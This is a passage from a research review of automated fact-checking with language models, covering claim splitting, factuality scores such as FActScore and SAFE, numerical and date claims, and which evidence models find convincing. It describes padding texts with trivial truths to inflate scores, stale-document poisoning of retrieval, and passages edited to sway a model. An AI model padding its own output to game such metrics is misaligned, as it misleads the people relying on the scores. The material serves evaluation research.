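On 200 claims from FoolMeTwice, a dataset collected through a game in which players tried to fool each other, SUCEA raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 67.5% to 75.0%, or 15 more correct verdicts. ProgramFC and three other methods that split claims gained at most 2.5 points over the same baseline. With a search method that matches words, SUCEA raised the share of claims with a relevant passage in the top ten results from 23.5% to 33.5%. But the verdicts were right for 68.5% of claims, far more than the search results can explain. Liu, Zhao and colleagues suspect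 that the models sometimes relied on stored knowledge.

The verifier leaned towards Refuted even without splitting claims. With the plain search, Llama-3.1-70B judged 79.4% of the false claims correctly but only 52.4% of the true ones, probably because missing evidence makes a true claim look unsupported. The same lean in a step-by-step method therefore does not prove that errors accumulated across steps.

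The gains on WiCE, a set of longer claims from Wikipedia, are less meaningful. SUCEA raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy there from 33.7% to 39.0%, but a verifier that always answered "partially supported" would have scored 60%, because that is the correct label for 215 of the 358 claims.

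## What goes wrong when a text is split into atomic claims?

A verifier can choose whether to split a single claim, but splitting is harder to avoid when the text is a long answer written by a language model. Such answers mix true and false statements, so one verdict would not be very informative. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found an average of 4.4 facts in each sentence of ChatGPT's biographies, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. They proposed splitting a text into atomic claims, short statements of one fact each, and reporting the text's factual precision, which is the share of these claims that a trusted source supports.

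### The scoring procedure

For a text *y*, the score is:

f(*y*) = (atomic claims in *y* that the source supports) / (all atomic claims in *y*)

A model's FActScore is the share of atomic claims in each response that the source supports, averaged over the prompts the model answers. The definition assumes that the source clearly settles each claim, that all claims matter equally and that the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies checked against Wikipedia because they come close to meeting these conditions.

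A language model split biographies of 183 people into atomic claims, annotators corrected the claims, and a second group checked each one. The share of claims judged true was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which searches the web. The human work cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues automated the checking. Their software finds Wikipedia passages for each claim and uses a language model to judge whether the claim is true. For each of the three models, at least one version of the software came within two points of the human score, but no single version did so for all three. Total scores can also agree when individual verdicts are wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

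SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, 2024) follows the same plan but checks the claims with Google searches. *HalluLens* (2025) explains that SAFE also accounts for how much a text covers. SAFE's measure, F1@K, combines precision with a recall term, which is the number of supported claims divided by a target number K, capped at 1.

The splits below show how much depends on the way a sentence is divided. The sentence, "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic", and the first four splits come from *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024). The last split is an illustration. Babbage was in fact an English mathematician, philosopher and engineer.

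| Split | Atomic claims about Babbage | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | mathematician; philosopher; food critic; French | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Too coarse | French mathematician; philosopher and food critic | 0 of 2 | 0% |
| With omissions | mathematician | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| With additions | mathematician; philosopher; engineer; dancer; food critic; French | 3 of 6 | 50% |
| With padding | the four complete claims; a person; worked in mathematics | 4 of 6 | 67% |

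The split with additions gets the same score as the complete one only by chance, because it includes one true claim and one false claim that are not in the sentence.

### Faulty splits

Claims often lose context when a text is split. In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) used FActScore's prompt to split a passage about the Su-57, a Russian fighter jet. One resulting claim was "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which leaves out both the aircraft and what its performance affects. Unresolved pronouns and missing dates cause the same problem. For example, "The company made a loss" may be true of one year but false of the year the text was about.

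Over-splitting can also drop a condition. Shortening "the drug prevents strokes in patients over 65" to "the drug prevents strokes" makes the claim broader, and it may now be false. Dropping a qualification marked by "if", "only" or "except" carries the same risk. Some cuts are harmless because the short version follows from the long one, as when "Alfred Hitchcock died in 1980" becomes "Alfred Hitchcock died".

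Some splitters add content that isn't in the original text. Wanner and colleagues tested one that used a grammatical parser, then a language model to turn the fragments into sentences. From a sentence about the mathematician John Nash's degrees, it produced the claim that "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". The splitter's mistake then counts against the model that wrote the biography.

Omitting claims can inflate the score, because a false statement that never reaches the verifier cannot lower it. The prompt from VeriScore, a metric that keeps only verifiable claims, left out the sentence about what the Su-57's success would depend on. Hu and colleagues count this as an error, though one could defend leaving out a prediction that no source can confirm.

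Duplicate claims can make the score too high or too low. A splitter might turn the statement that Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969 into four claims: the full statement, the same without the year, the same without the year or the mission, and "Michael Collins was a pilot". If the text had the year wrong, three of the four would still count as correct. If Collins had not been a pilot at all, one mistake would count four times.

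Estimates of how often splitters make mistakes vary. *WiCE* (2023) found a missing clause in 5 of 30 examples and over-splitting in 4. *VetScore* (2026) examined 120 splits of answers to veterinary questions and found problems in 11, most of them minor. Five slightly changed the meaning, three did not split the text fully, two contained an unresolved reference and one produced uninformative claims. None omitted or invented facts. Correcting those 11 splits by hand changed their scores by an average of 0.07, or 0.006 across all 120. Splitting may have improved as models have, but the two studies used different texts and standards.

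### How much context to put back

The usual remedy for lost context is decontextualisation, rewriting each atomic claim so that it makes sense alone. Replacing "she" with a name isn't always enough. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, give the example of a text that wrongly credits Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, with a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. An athlete with the same name did win one, so a verifier could find evidence for "Ann Jansson won a medal" and mark the claim as supported.

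Adding more detail to a claim can make it harder to verify. If a claim about a player's medal calls her "the Swedish footballer born on 6 May 1957 who played for Hammarby IF", the verifier must confirm her birth date and club as well as the medal. Few documents mention all three, so even a true claim could fail.

Gunjal and Durrett therefore propose molecular facts. A molecular fact must uniquely identify the people, events and circumstances in the claim, and the best wording that does so is the one that the most documents would fully support. "The Swedish footballer" is better than the birthday by this test. Their method prompts GPT-4 Turbo to check whether several people or things share a name. If so, the model picks a type of detail that would distinguish them, such as a profession, and adds it to the claim. The method depends on the model having information about the namesake, and it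 assumes that only one name in each claim is ambiguous.

To measure the harm from too much context, they took 812 claims from ChatGPT answers and rewrote the resulting atomic claims with either SAFE's prompt or a simpler one. One claim was that an album was released in 2018. The rewritten version added that it was a compilation album, a detail from a separate claim in the same answer. A language model then wrote evidence that supported every claim in the answer except the one that the album was a compilation. The rewritten claim failed against this evidence, although the release date was right.

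Such failures affected 3.9% of claims with SAFE's prompt and 13.4% with the simpler one. Gunjal and Durrett read these cases and agreed that the rewrite contained too much in 43.8% and 72.5% of them, or about 1.7% and 9.7% of all claims. If errors were independent, a 15-claim answer would have at least one such error 23% of the time with SAFE's prompt and 78% with the simpler one. These figures are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the evidence was written to expose the problem.

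An alternative is to keep the atomic claim short and show the verifier the full claim next to it. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) includes this as a second check on each part before combining the verdicts. The verifier can then use the full claim as context without having to confirm all of it, provided it can distinguish the full claim from the atomic one.

### The splitter changes the score

Wanner and colleagues tested how much FActScore depends on the method used to split a text into claims. They split 500 biographies from each of 12 language models with several methods, keeping everything else fixed. The scores for the same biographies changed with the method.

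One study compared splitters by counting how many atomic claims per biography the original sentence supported. The study's own prompt, whose worked examples break sentences into single properties and relations, produced 42.3. FActScore's prompt produced about 32, the parser-based method 29.2 and the prompt from WiCE 20.0. Two prompts with different instructions and the same worked examples gave similar splits, which suggests the examples mattered more than the instructions. Using one fixed example instead of seven barely changed the results.

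Wanner and colleagues prefer the splitter with the highest count, but a splitter that states one fact four ways gets four points for it. They noticed that FActScore's prompt often produces claims that repeat an earlier one with a detail added, so its count is partly inflated.

They also recommend deleting any atomic claim that the original sentence does not support before checking the rest, which is easier to accept. This raised the FActScore in nearly every case, which suggests that the deleted claims were often false as well. It removed about four claims per biography from the parser-based splits, but only 1.2 of 43.5 from the splits made with their own prompt.

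### When splitting lowers accuracy

Splitting a claim can change its score without making the score worse, so Hu and colleagues tested whether splitting led to correct verdicts. They used three splitting prompts and combined the scores for the parts into a verdict of Supported or Unsupported. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average accuracy across the two labels, in percent. A verifier that guesses would score 50%. AlignScore and MiniCheck are models trained to judge whether a text supports a claim, while GPT-4o-mini is prompted to do so.

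| Splitting prompt | Single claims (WiCE), AlignScore | Single claims (WiCE), MiniCheck | ChatGPT answers (FELM), MiniCheck | ChatGPT answers (FELM), GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No splitting | 54.8 | 80.0 | 56.8 | 65.3 |
| VeriScore | 52.2 | 74.7 | 59.0 | 67.3 |
| WiCE | 56.3 | 76.8 | 58.8 | 64.4 |
| FActScore | 56.9 | 71.1 | 56.3 | 57.9 |

FActScore's prompt, which splits text most finely, caused the two largest losses, 8.9 points for MiniCheck on single claims and 7.4 points for GPT-4o-mini on whole answers. No gain exceeded 2.2 points, which amounts to only a few verdicts on the 184 answers in the FELM set.

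Hu and colleagues explain the pattern as a trade-off. Splitting helps when:

A(part) · (1 − E) > A(whole) · (1 − *e*)

A is the verifier's accuracy, *e* is the chance of a search error for the whole claim, and E covers the errors from splitting and from all the separate searches. A strong verifier already has a high A(whole), so it has less to gain from splitting. They did not measure E, but they varied the possible gain by joining between one and nine sentences from Bing Chat answers. They then told GPT-4o to split each text into a fixed number of parts. For single sentences, F1 fell steadily from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine parts. For texts of nine sentences, it rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six parts, then fell back to 0.62 with nine.

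Correcting the splits recovers much of the lost accuracy. When GPT-4o listed the errors in each split and then redid the split, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy with FActScore's prompt rose from 57.9% to 67.0% on the ChatGPT answers, slightly above its accuracy without splitting. The corrections may also have reduced the number of parts, which would have helped by itself.

The effect of splitting a claim depends on the evidence as well as the wording. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* reports that splitting raised F1 by 0.0625 on one dataset when each part came with its own evidence. When every part came with the evidence for the whole claim instead, splitting barely changed F1 on that dataset and lowered it by 0.0672 on another.

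Splitting clearly helps with some claims. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes a medical claim with two well-supported parts and one contradicted part. The claim looked supported when judged as a whole, but judging the parts separately exposed the false one. The outcome depends on how the verdicts are combined, however, and the paper gives two rules. Under a majority vote, the two supported parts would outvote the false one and the error would return. Under the other rule, any refuted part refutes the claim. This gives the right answer here, but it brings back the compounding of errors that makes long true claims hard to accept.

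### Padding the score

A more basic weakness of factual precision is that a writer can raise it without correcting any errors. If 5 of a text's 10 claims are true, adding 20 obviously true claims raises its score from 50% to 83% (25 of 30). Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *CORE* that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by repeating that he is a human.

They tested this by fine-tuning Mistral-7B and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, to write either uninformative or repetitive texts. They also built CORE, a filter between the splitter and the verifier. It removes atomic claims that follow from a list of near-certain statements, such as "this person exists" or "this person is famous". From the rest, it selects claims so that none follows from another, giving more weight to those that would surprise someone who knew only the listed statements. For the Collins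 example, it would keep one claim instead of four.

The table gives factual precision in percent, without and then with the filter.

| Texts and metric | Mistral, ordinary | Mistral, uninformative | Mistral, repetitive | GPT-2, uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, FActScore | 54.0 → 49.6 | 83.0 → 36.2 | 78.0 → 21.9 | 82.2 → 0.7 |
| Biographies, SAFE | 61.7 → 61.3 | 84.8 → 29.6 | 80.6 → 14.5 | 70.3 → 0.4 |
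| Culture and entertainment, FActScore | 81.5 → 79.7 | 88.7 → 40.4 | 87.9 → 26.4 | 87.1 → 3.4 |
| Geography, FActScore | 79.9 → 78.3 | 86.7 → 53.7 | 84.9 → 32.7 | 75.8 → 1.7 |
| Medicine, SAFE | 83.4 → 71.3 | 83.6 → 4.2 | 87.3 → 1.8 | 49.5 → 0.0 |

Without the filter, GPT-2's empty biographies scored 28 points higher than Mistral's ordinary ones. The filter brought the scores of all padded texts well below those of ordinary texts. It lowered the scores of ordinary texts only slightly, except in medicine, where they fell 12 points, perhaps because the filter treated some useful medical statements as obvious.

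Attacks on the FEVER verifiers worked by causing a wrong verdict, but padding works even if every verdict is right. FactEval's phrase "and true is true" had to confuse a model to do damage, whereas a metric that splits texts can count an obvious truth as one more supported claim. The fine-tuned verifiers did not have this weakness because FEVER's annotators wrote claims that each contained a single fact, so nothing had to split them. The splitter is useful in other roles, as in AtomEval's check on rewritten claims, but its mistakes carry over into any score that depends on it.

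CORE closes only part of the gap. A person or a language model has to supply the list of obvious statements, and the filter depends on other models to judge whether one statement follows from another. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues do not claim that it stops every form of padding. A writer could still add true, specific facts of little interest, such as the population of the subject's birthplace, unless the optional relevance check removes them. Precision also remains the only measure, so a biography of one correct, informative sentence would score 100%.

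F1@K penalises short texts, but it makes padding more rewarding. *FactAlign* (2024) uses F1@100 as its main measure of models trained to be more factual. At this setting, a text with 20 supported claims out of 40 has a precision of 50%, a recall of 20% and an F1 of 29%. Adding 60 obvious truths would raise all three figures to 80%. A relevance check may remove some of them, but SAFE's precision rose by 23 points in the biography test despite its extra processing steps.

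Newer metrics address other parts of the problem. VeriScore keeps only claims that a source can verify, but trivial claims such as "Joe Biden is a human" are easy to verify. VetScore weights claims by risk, whereas FActScore weights them equally and would give 95% to an answer with 19 harmless true claims and one dangerously wrong dose. Risk weights should also make trivial claims raise a score less, if the weighting gives them little value. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues tested only FActScore, a variant of it with Wanner and colleagues' splitter, and SAFE, so their results do not show how well the later metrics resist padding.

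## Why are numbers, dates and comparisons still hard?

An atomic claim can still be hard to check if the single fact it states is a number. *QuanTemp* (V, Anand and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a claim that American families making $86,000 would pay an average of $794 more tax under a Republican plan. The claim is false because the increase applied to about 8 million of the nearly 122 million households in the lower three fifths of earners. A verifier that only matched numbers would accept it, because both $86,000 and $794 appear in the evidence.

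A claim can be wrong about its denominator, the group that the figure describes. It can also confuse units, such as a national total and an amount per person, or give the wrong period for a figure. A verifier also has to decide how much rounding to allow and notice which way a comparison points. If a film grossed $24.9 million, a claim that it grossed about $25 million is fair, but a claim that it grossed more than $25 million is wrong.

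### Six ways to change a number

*NumPert* (Aarnes and Setty, 2025) tested verifiers with six kinds of edit to the numbers in a claim. The table shows each edit applied to the claim that the US unemployment rate was 3.5% in February 2020. The claim is simplified from an example in the follow-up study, *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (Aarnes and Setty, 2026).

| Edit | The rate in the claim | Label |
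|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | True |
| Number in words, same value | three point five percent | True |
| Number in words, new value | six percent | False |
| Approximation, near the value | about 3.5% | True |
| Approximation, far from the value | about 5% | False |
| Range that contains the value | between 3% and 4% | True |
| Range that excludes the value | between 5% and 6% | False |
| Negation | -3.5% | False |
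| Masking | #### | False |
| Random replacement | 8.1% | False |

Negation here means adding a minus sign, not the word "not". A reader could reasonably take the sign for a typing error, since unemployment cannot be negative. Claims with the number masked are labelled false by convention. Not Enough Information would fit them better, because a statement with its number missing is not false, but both studies use only the labels true and false.

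The full example also gets the direction of change wrong. It labels as true the statement that the rate "fell to" 3.5% in February, although the quoted evidence reports no change from January.

Both studies take their claims from QuanTemp, which contains 15,514 claims with numbers or dates, drawn from 45 fact-checking organisations. About 58% are false, 19% true and 23% conflicting (partly right). V, Anand and colleagues searched the web for evidence and removed results from more than 150 fact-checking sites. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (V, Prabhu and Anand, 2025) later introduced QuanTemp++, which supplies relevant evidence for each claim.

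### Prompted models and changed numbers

For NumPert, Aarnes and Setty left out the conflicting claims and kept 260 true and 604 false ones. They gave each model the evidence without any summary of the verdict. Software edited the numbers, and people checked the edits. The main comparison covers eight models, some of which were tested both with and without extended reasoning.

In the hardest test, an edit makes a true claim false. The table shows accuracy in percent when the prompt contained only instructions. The correct answer is "true" in the top row and "false" in the others.

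| Edit | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 32B with reasoning | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3 | 86.0 | 80.0 | 76.2 | 82.7 |
| Random replacement | 91.1 | 87.9 | 90.6 | 89.2 | 96.7 |
| Range | 82.5 | 87.6 | 91.5 | 92.0 | 93.1 |
| Approximation | 87.7 | 89.4 | 88.8 | 93.5 | 95.3 |
| Number in words | 68.5 | 78.2 | 73.2 | 86.4 | 83.6 |
| Negation | 62.8 | 34.0 | 47.1 | 33.3 | 54.9 |
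| Masking | 10.8 | 12.4 | 19.3 | 19.7 | 25.8 |

Aarnes and Setty summarise the results as falls of up to 62% for leading proprietary systems. That matches Gemini's fall on masked claims, from 85.0% to 22.9%, when the prompt included two worked examples. But in their full results, GPT-4o lost 73 percentage points on masked claims under the same prompt, and Llama lost 83.

These drops are weak evidence about the models' arithmetic, because on masked claims the models mostly answered as if the number were still there. GPT-4o accepted 80% of the original claims and 81% of the masked ones. In their written reasoning, the models often treated the masked number as a blank to fill in. In one case, Gemini found the missing figure in the evidence (more than $11 million spent on vehicles) and marked the claim true. Models also dismissed minus signs as misplaced hyphens.

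Numbers written in words seem to be the next hardest edit, but this may be because the changes were small, not because the numbers were spelled out. Aarnes and Setty multiplied a value by 0.5, 0.6, 1.4 or 1.5 to make an approximation false, but raised it by only 10% to make a number in words false. In one example, New York received about $12,000 in federal aid per COVID-19 case according to the evidence, and "about thirteen thousand, two hundred dollars" according to the edited claim. Gemini's output described the claim as "essentially true", and some human fact-checkers would probably agree.

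The apparent gains are also misleading. GPT-5 scored 17 points higher on false approximations than on unedited claims, but this compares how often it rejects false claims with how often it accepts true ones. Its 95.2% accuracy on ordinary false claims is a better baseline. Compared with that, GPT-5 lost about 2 points on approximations and 9 on numbers written as words.

Some models also rejected edited claims that were still true. When a range containing the correct figure replaced the figure itself, Gemini accepted only 43.9% of the claims, compared with 82.7% of the originals. GPT-4o accepted 55.3% of the edited claims. GPT-5 hardly changed, accepting 73.4% of them and 76.2% of the originals. Part of Gemini's success on false ranges therefore comes from rejecting ranges in general. Writing the correct number in words did little harm to the accuracy of any of these models.

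### Longer inputs and worked examples

Aarnes and Setty also conclude that longer context generally reduces accuracy, based mainly on comparing the claims that two reasoning models got right and wrong. On approximated claims, Qwen's prompts averaged 2,159 tokens when it was wrong and 1,304 when it was right. Its reasoning averaged 1,265 tokens when it was wrong and 371 when it was right. In one extreme case, it wrote almost 7,000 tokens and repeated the figure from the evidence 198 times.

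Aarnes and Setty did not lengthen the evidence for the same claim, so harder claims may explain both the longer prompts and the errors, as with the long reasoning chains that Bu and colleagues counted. For Gemini, the difference in prompt length was only about 3%. Adding two worked examples lowered accuracy in many cases, and Llama's fell from 82.5% to 58.0% on false ranges, but the content of the examples could have caused these drops as easily as their length.

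A different set of examples helped. Aarnes and Setty added six short examples to the prompts for Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, one for each type of edit, such as a claim that Saturn has 789 moons beside evidence that it has 274. Without extended reasoning, Qwen's accuracy rose from 16.4% to 67.6% on masked claims, from 43.1% to 76.5% on negative numbers and from 58.8% to 73.7% on numbers in words. Gemini's accuracy rose from 54.9% to 74.5% on negative numbers, but only from 25.8% to 29.1% on masked claims.

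All six examples have the answer "false", which could push a model towards that answer for any claim, and to some extent it did. With reasoning, Gemini accepted 63.1% of the unedited true claims, down from 71.5%, and Qwen accepted 62.1% of the true approximations, down from 79.4%. But this cannot explain all of the recovery, because without reasoning, Qwen lost only 5 points on unedited true claims while gaining 51 on masked ones. The examples had probably taught it the intended label for claims containing a row of # signs.

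### Training on changed numbers

In the follow-up study, Aarnes and Setty fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on QuanTemp claims. They used QLoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. They trained some versions only on unedited claims and others on a mixture of unedited and edited ones. The table again covers the hardest test, in which the edit makes a true claim false. The first three models were not fine-tuned for the task.

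| Edit | GPT-5.4 Pro | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 8B | 8B trained on unedited claims | 0.6B trained on the mixture | 8B trained on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1 | 85.6 | 86.4 | 95.8 | 84.9 | 93.2 |
| Random replacement | 90.1 | 86.4 | 87.0 | 12.5 | 95.4 | 99.5 |
| Range | 93.4 | 86.7 | 82.4 | 9.5 | 79.0 | 95.8 |
| Approximation | 92.7 | 88.6 | 85.1 | 8.6 | 87.1 | 95.7 |
| Number in words | 86.1 | 78.9 | 69.6 | 7.4 | 76.9 | 96.3 |
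| Negation | 39.2 | 36.0 | 27.3 | 7.7 | 100.0 | 98.1 |
| Masking | 17.0 | 16.2 | 8.9 | 5.6 | 99.5 | 100.0 |

After ordinary fine-tuning on unedited claims, the 8B model accepted almost every edited claim that had originally been true, whatever the new number was. Aarnes and Setty conclude that it learned to confirm the wording of the claim instead of comparing it with the evidence. The evidence may have encouraged this, since much of it appears to come from articles about the original claim. A model could learn to recognise whether an article endorses a claim and ignore the figures. Either way, fine-tuning taught the model a shortcut that it had hardly used before, much as training on FEVER had done with BERT.

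Training on the mixture restored accuracy to between 96% and 100%. The 0.6B version beat the untrained 32B model by a wide margin on masked and negative numbers but did worse on ranges, approximations and numbers in words. Its average lead over GPT-5.4 Pro, 88.4% to 74.0%, follows the same pattern. Without masking and negation, whose labels are the most debatable, the averages are about 90% for GPT-5.4 Pro, 84% for the 0.6B model and 97% for the 8B model. The 8B model therefore still leads, but by much less than the headline figures suggest.

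When an edit left a true claim true, the 8B model trained on the mixture accepted 91.4% of the claims, compared with 84.9% for the untrained 8B model and 80.3% for GPT-5.4 Pro. Its result therefore did not come from rejecting claims indiscriminately.

### Better reasoning or familiar edits?

Leaving one kind of edit out of the training data and then testing on it helps show whether the training taught a general skill. When approximations, ranges or random replacements were left out, accuracy on the missing kind stayed between 94% and 98%. When numbers written as words were left out, accuracy on them was 62.0%, lower than before any training. When masking, which replaces a number with # signs, was left out, accuracy on it was 13.4%. The model could apply what it learned to some new edits, but it rarely rejected masked numbers unless it had seen them labelled false in training.

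Aarnes and Setty also compared results by how much the edit changed the number. Training raised accuracy by 7.5 points when the new value was within 10% of the old one and by 2.9 points when the difference exceeded 100%. They argue that a model that had only learned to recognise artificial edits would improve equally on all edits, or most on the conspicuous ones. But the untrained model was already right 96.7% of the time on the largest changes, so it had little room to improve. Training removed 62% of errors on the smallest changes and 88% on the largest, so the comparison doesn't show whether the model had only learned to recognise artificial edits.

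Tests on other datasets are more informative. On numerical claims from AVeriTeC, the trained and untrained 8B models were about equally accurate where both gave a usable answer, but the untrained model gave no usable answer in 37.5% of cases. On a set of Spanish claims, the trained model was more accurate.

The most revealing test used VitaminC, a dataset built from Wikipedia revisions. It pairs each claim with the same sentence before and after a revision, where a changed number makes one version support the claim and the other refute it. Because the claim stays the same, a model cannot rely on signs of editing in it. The untrained model judged both versions correctly for 84.3% of 5,227 pairs, compared with 54.5% for the model trained on edited claims.

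Many of the trained model's errors involved limits. For example, it accepted $24.9 million as support for the claim that a film had "grossed more than $25 million". It had evidently learned to check whether two numbers were close, which was enough for QuanTemp's edits but not for claims that a number is above or below a limit. A prompt that explained the rule for limits raised the share of correct pairs only to 69.2%. The trained model may have done worse than the untrained one partly because it gave only a verdict, while the untrained model wrote several hundred tokens of reasoning before answering.

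Training on VitaminC itself raised the share of correct pairs to 96.6%, but the model then got only 80.9% of QuanTemp claims right. A model trained on both datasets got 97.2% of pairs and 98.2% of QuanTemp claims right. These results are consistent with models learning particular kinds of comparison, some broader than the edits they saw, without acquiring a general ability to reason about quantities.

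### Claims about time

The date in a claim can change the verdict even when every number is right. Mamta and Cocarascu found that Llama and Mistral were less accurate on claims with dates, but their subgroup results don't show why. Claims with "since" are harder still, because the person making the claim can choose the starting year that best suits their argument.

*TSVer* (Strong and Vlachos, 2025) contains 304 such claims from 41 fact-checking organisations. A verifier must find the relevant figures among 400 yearly series from Our World in Data, choose the period and give one of four verdicts, including one for conflicting evidence or cherry-picking. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 63.6% of claims, while always answering Refuted would have scored about 54%. The 63.6% score reflects errors in both finding and interpreting the data.

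One of the claims, made by Boris Johnson in 2021, was about Britain's emissions and economic growth. Gemini chose a sensible starting year, 1990, but stopped at 2019 and concluded that the data supported the claim. The human annotators included 2020 because Johnson's figures left out the effect of the pandemic.

A related problem is evidence that was once correct but no longer is. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested this in question answering with 317 cases in which official guidance, law, software or platform rules had changed. When given a single outdated document, one Llama model abandoned 30% of the answers it had got right without any document, and a Qwen model abandoned 37%.

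In 50 of the cases, the old document stayed the same and only the date on which the model was supposed to be answering changed. The models' answers changed little. When the prompt also stated when the old guidance had stopped applying, Qwen2.5 72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. Llama 3.1 70B switched in 47 when this information was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a small table. Smaller models improved less.

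Ahmed and colleagues interpret this as a failure to use dates, but the dates alone may not have been enough. A guideline from 2015 could still apply in 2025, and a model that doesn't know the guideline was replaced cannot tell from the two years. To check an "as of" claim, a verifier may need to know when its evidence expired as well as when it was published.

Dates do help in other settings. *Concept-Grounded Attention* (2026) reports that adding dates to the evidence raised three large models' accuracy on questions about time by 17 to 25 points, with another language model grading the answers. Dates may be more useful for choosing between an old document and a newer one than for deciding whether a single old document is still accurate.

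The test's labels can also go out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) examined five widely used factuality benchmarks and found that a considerable share of the samples no longer matched current facts. A verifier with current evidence could be marked wrong for a correct verdict.

None of these studies repeats the date attack of Hidey and colleagues, which replaced "in 2001" with "4 years before 2005". Aarnes and Setty say their edits do not cover date arithmetic or unit conversion.

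### More than, the first, the largest

Comparisons make up 10.6% of the claims in QuanTemp. One is the claim that a vaccine safety body recorded 20 times as many adverse reactions to COVID-19 vaccines as the Australian regulator did. To check it, a verifier needs both counts for the same period, based on the same definition of an adverse reaction.

V, Anand and colleagues measured how well a fine-tuned RoBERTa verifier did on each kind of claim. The table shows its average F1 scores in percent with three sources of evidence: a web search for the claim itself, a search for questions derived from it, and professional fact-checkers' explanations.

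| Kind of claim | Search for the claim | Search for questions | Fact-checkers' explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 49.6 | 53.3 | 60.9 |
| Times and dates | 60.3 | 61.5 | 66.6 |
| Ranges | 48.8 | 56.0 | 58.4 |
| Comparisons | 40.7 | 53.6 | 60.7 |

Comparisons were by far the hardest claims to check when the software searched for the claim as written, but they were no harder than statistics when it had the fact-checkers' explanations. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to be in finding the two quantities being compared. The explanations may also have contained hints of the verdict, which would make every kind of claim look easier. The categories are approximate, since people agreed with the software's choice of category for only 199 of 250 claims.

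In 2024, prompted models did worse than this RoBERTa verifier. With the second kind of search, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 47.0% across all the claims and GPT-4 scored 36.5%, compared with 57.1% for RoBERTa. Both GPT models are now old, so these scores aren't evidence of what current models can do.

QuanTemp has no separate category for claims that something is the first or the largest, although these need more evidence than an ordinary comparison. One longer bridge refutes the claim that a bridge is the longest in Europe, but supporting the claim requires either a reliable ranking or the length of every serious rival. A page that only calls the bridge very long will share many words with the claim without settling it. Claims that something was the first need the same kind of evidence, with dates instead of lengths, and missing one rival can produce a wrong verdict.

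### What a calculator could fix

The prompts in both of Aarnes and Setty's studies contain only instructions, evidence and claims, sometimes with examples, so the models had to do any arithmetic in the text they generated. Code could check whether 24.9 is more than 25. It could also help with the data in TSVer, where the series that Gemini first selected fit within a million tokens in only 31% of cases. Strong and Vlachos gave their human annotators calculated averages, trends and extremes for the same reason.

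However, many of the errors occur before any calculation. A calculator can confirm that 8 million is about 6.5% of 122 million, but the verifier must first identify the share of households as relevant to a claim about an average tax increase. It must also decide whether a 10% discrepancy is acceptable and whether 2020 belongs in the comparison.

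## What makes a piece of evidence convincing to a language model?

Most of the tests so far supplied evidence that settled the claim. A verifier that searches the web often finds pages that contradict each other, and its verdict then depends on which ones it gives more weight. It should weigh them by their content, but models may also respond to cues such as the publisher's name, the date or the number of pages that carry the same story.

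Following a cue is often sensible. Someone who cannot check an unemployment figure has good reason to trust a national statistics office, because it has published such figures for years and other experts would notice its mistakes. They have much less reason to trust a page just because it contains the words "official statistics", which anyone can write. An experiment in which models follow a cue is therefore not enough to show that they are gullible, because that also depends on how easily someone could fake the cue.

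### Relevance and references

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, studied contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. GPT-4 wrote the questions, and Google found web pages that argued for each answer. The researchers took the most relevant passage from each page, showed a model one passage for "yes" and one for "no", and told it to answer using only those texts. A passage's win rate is:

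win rate = (trials in which the model gave the passage's answer) / (all trials against passages for the other answer)

Each pair appeared in both orders, so a passage with eight opponents had 16 trials. If the model's answer agreed with the passage in 12 of them, the passage's win rate was 75%.

Wan and colleagues tested five models from that period, including Llama 2 and GPT-4. A passage's readability made no difference to its win rate, but its similarity to the question mattered a great deal for every model except GPT-4. They then had another language model edit the passages. Adding scientific references, more information or a more objective tone left the win rate about the same or lowered it, compared with a control edit that added "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Win rates rose substantially when the edit added an opening line stating that the passage was about the question, or one sentence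 that made the passage's position obvious.

Wan and colleagues concluded that models rely too much on relevance and largely ignore features that people value. Some reliance on relevance is reasonable, since a passage that addresses the question is better evidence than one on a related topic. Being swayed by the announcement is a clearer fault because the announcement adds no evidence. The result for references is harder to interpret because the editing model probably made them up, unless it could look them up, and the other models were right to ignore made-up references. The questions also have no agreed answers, so the win rates cannot show that a model chose the wrong side.

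The models did not receive the web address or publication date of any passage. One question asked whether Florida panthers are on the brink of extinction, and the passages described the population at different times. Yes and no may both have been right when the pages appeared, so a reader would want the dates to choose between them.

### Position, length and tone

The order of the documents in a prompt can affect a model's answer, even though it has nothing to do with which document is right unless it follows a search engine's ranking. Wan and colleagues therefore tested both orders. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) did the same in *Whose Facts Win?*, where they gave 13 open models two conflicting tables of facts about an invented person, building or event and asked which value was correct.

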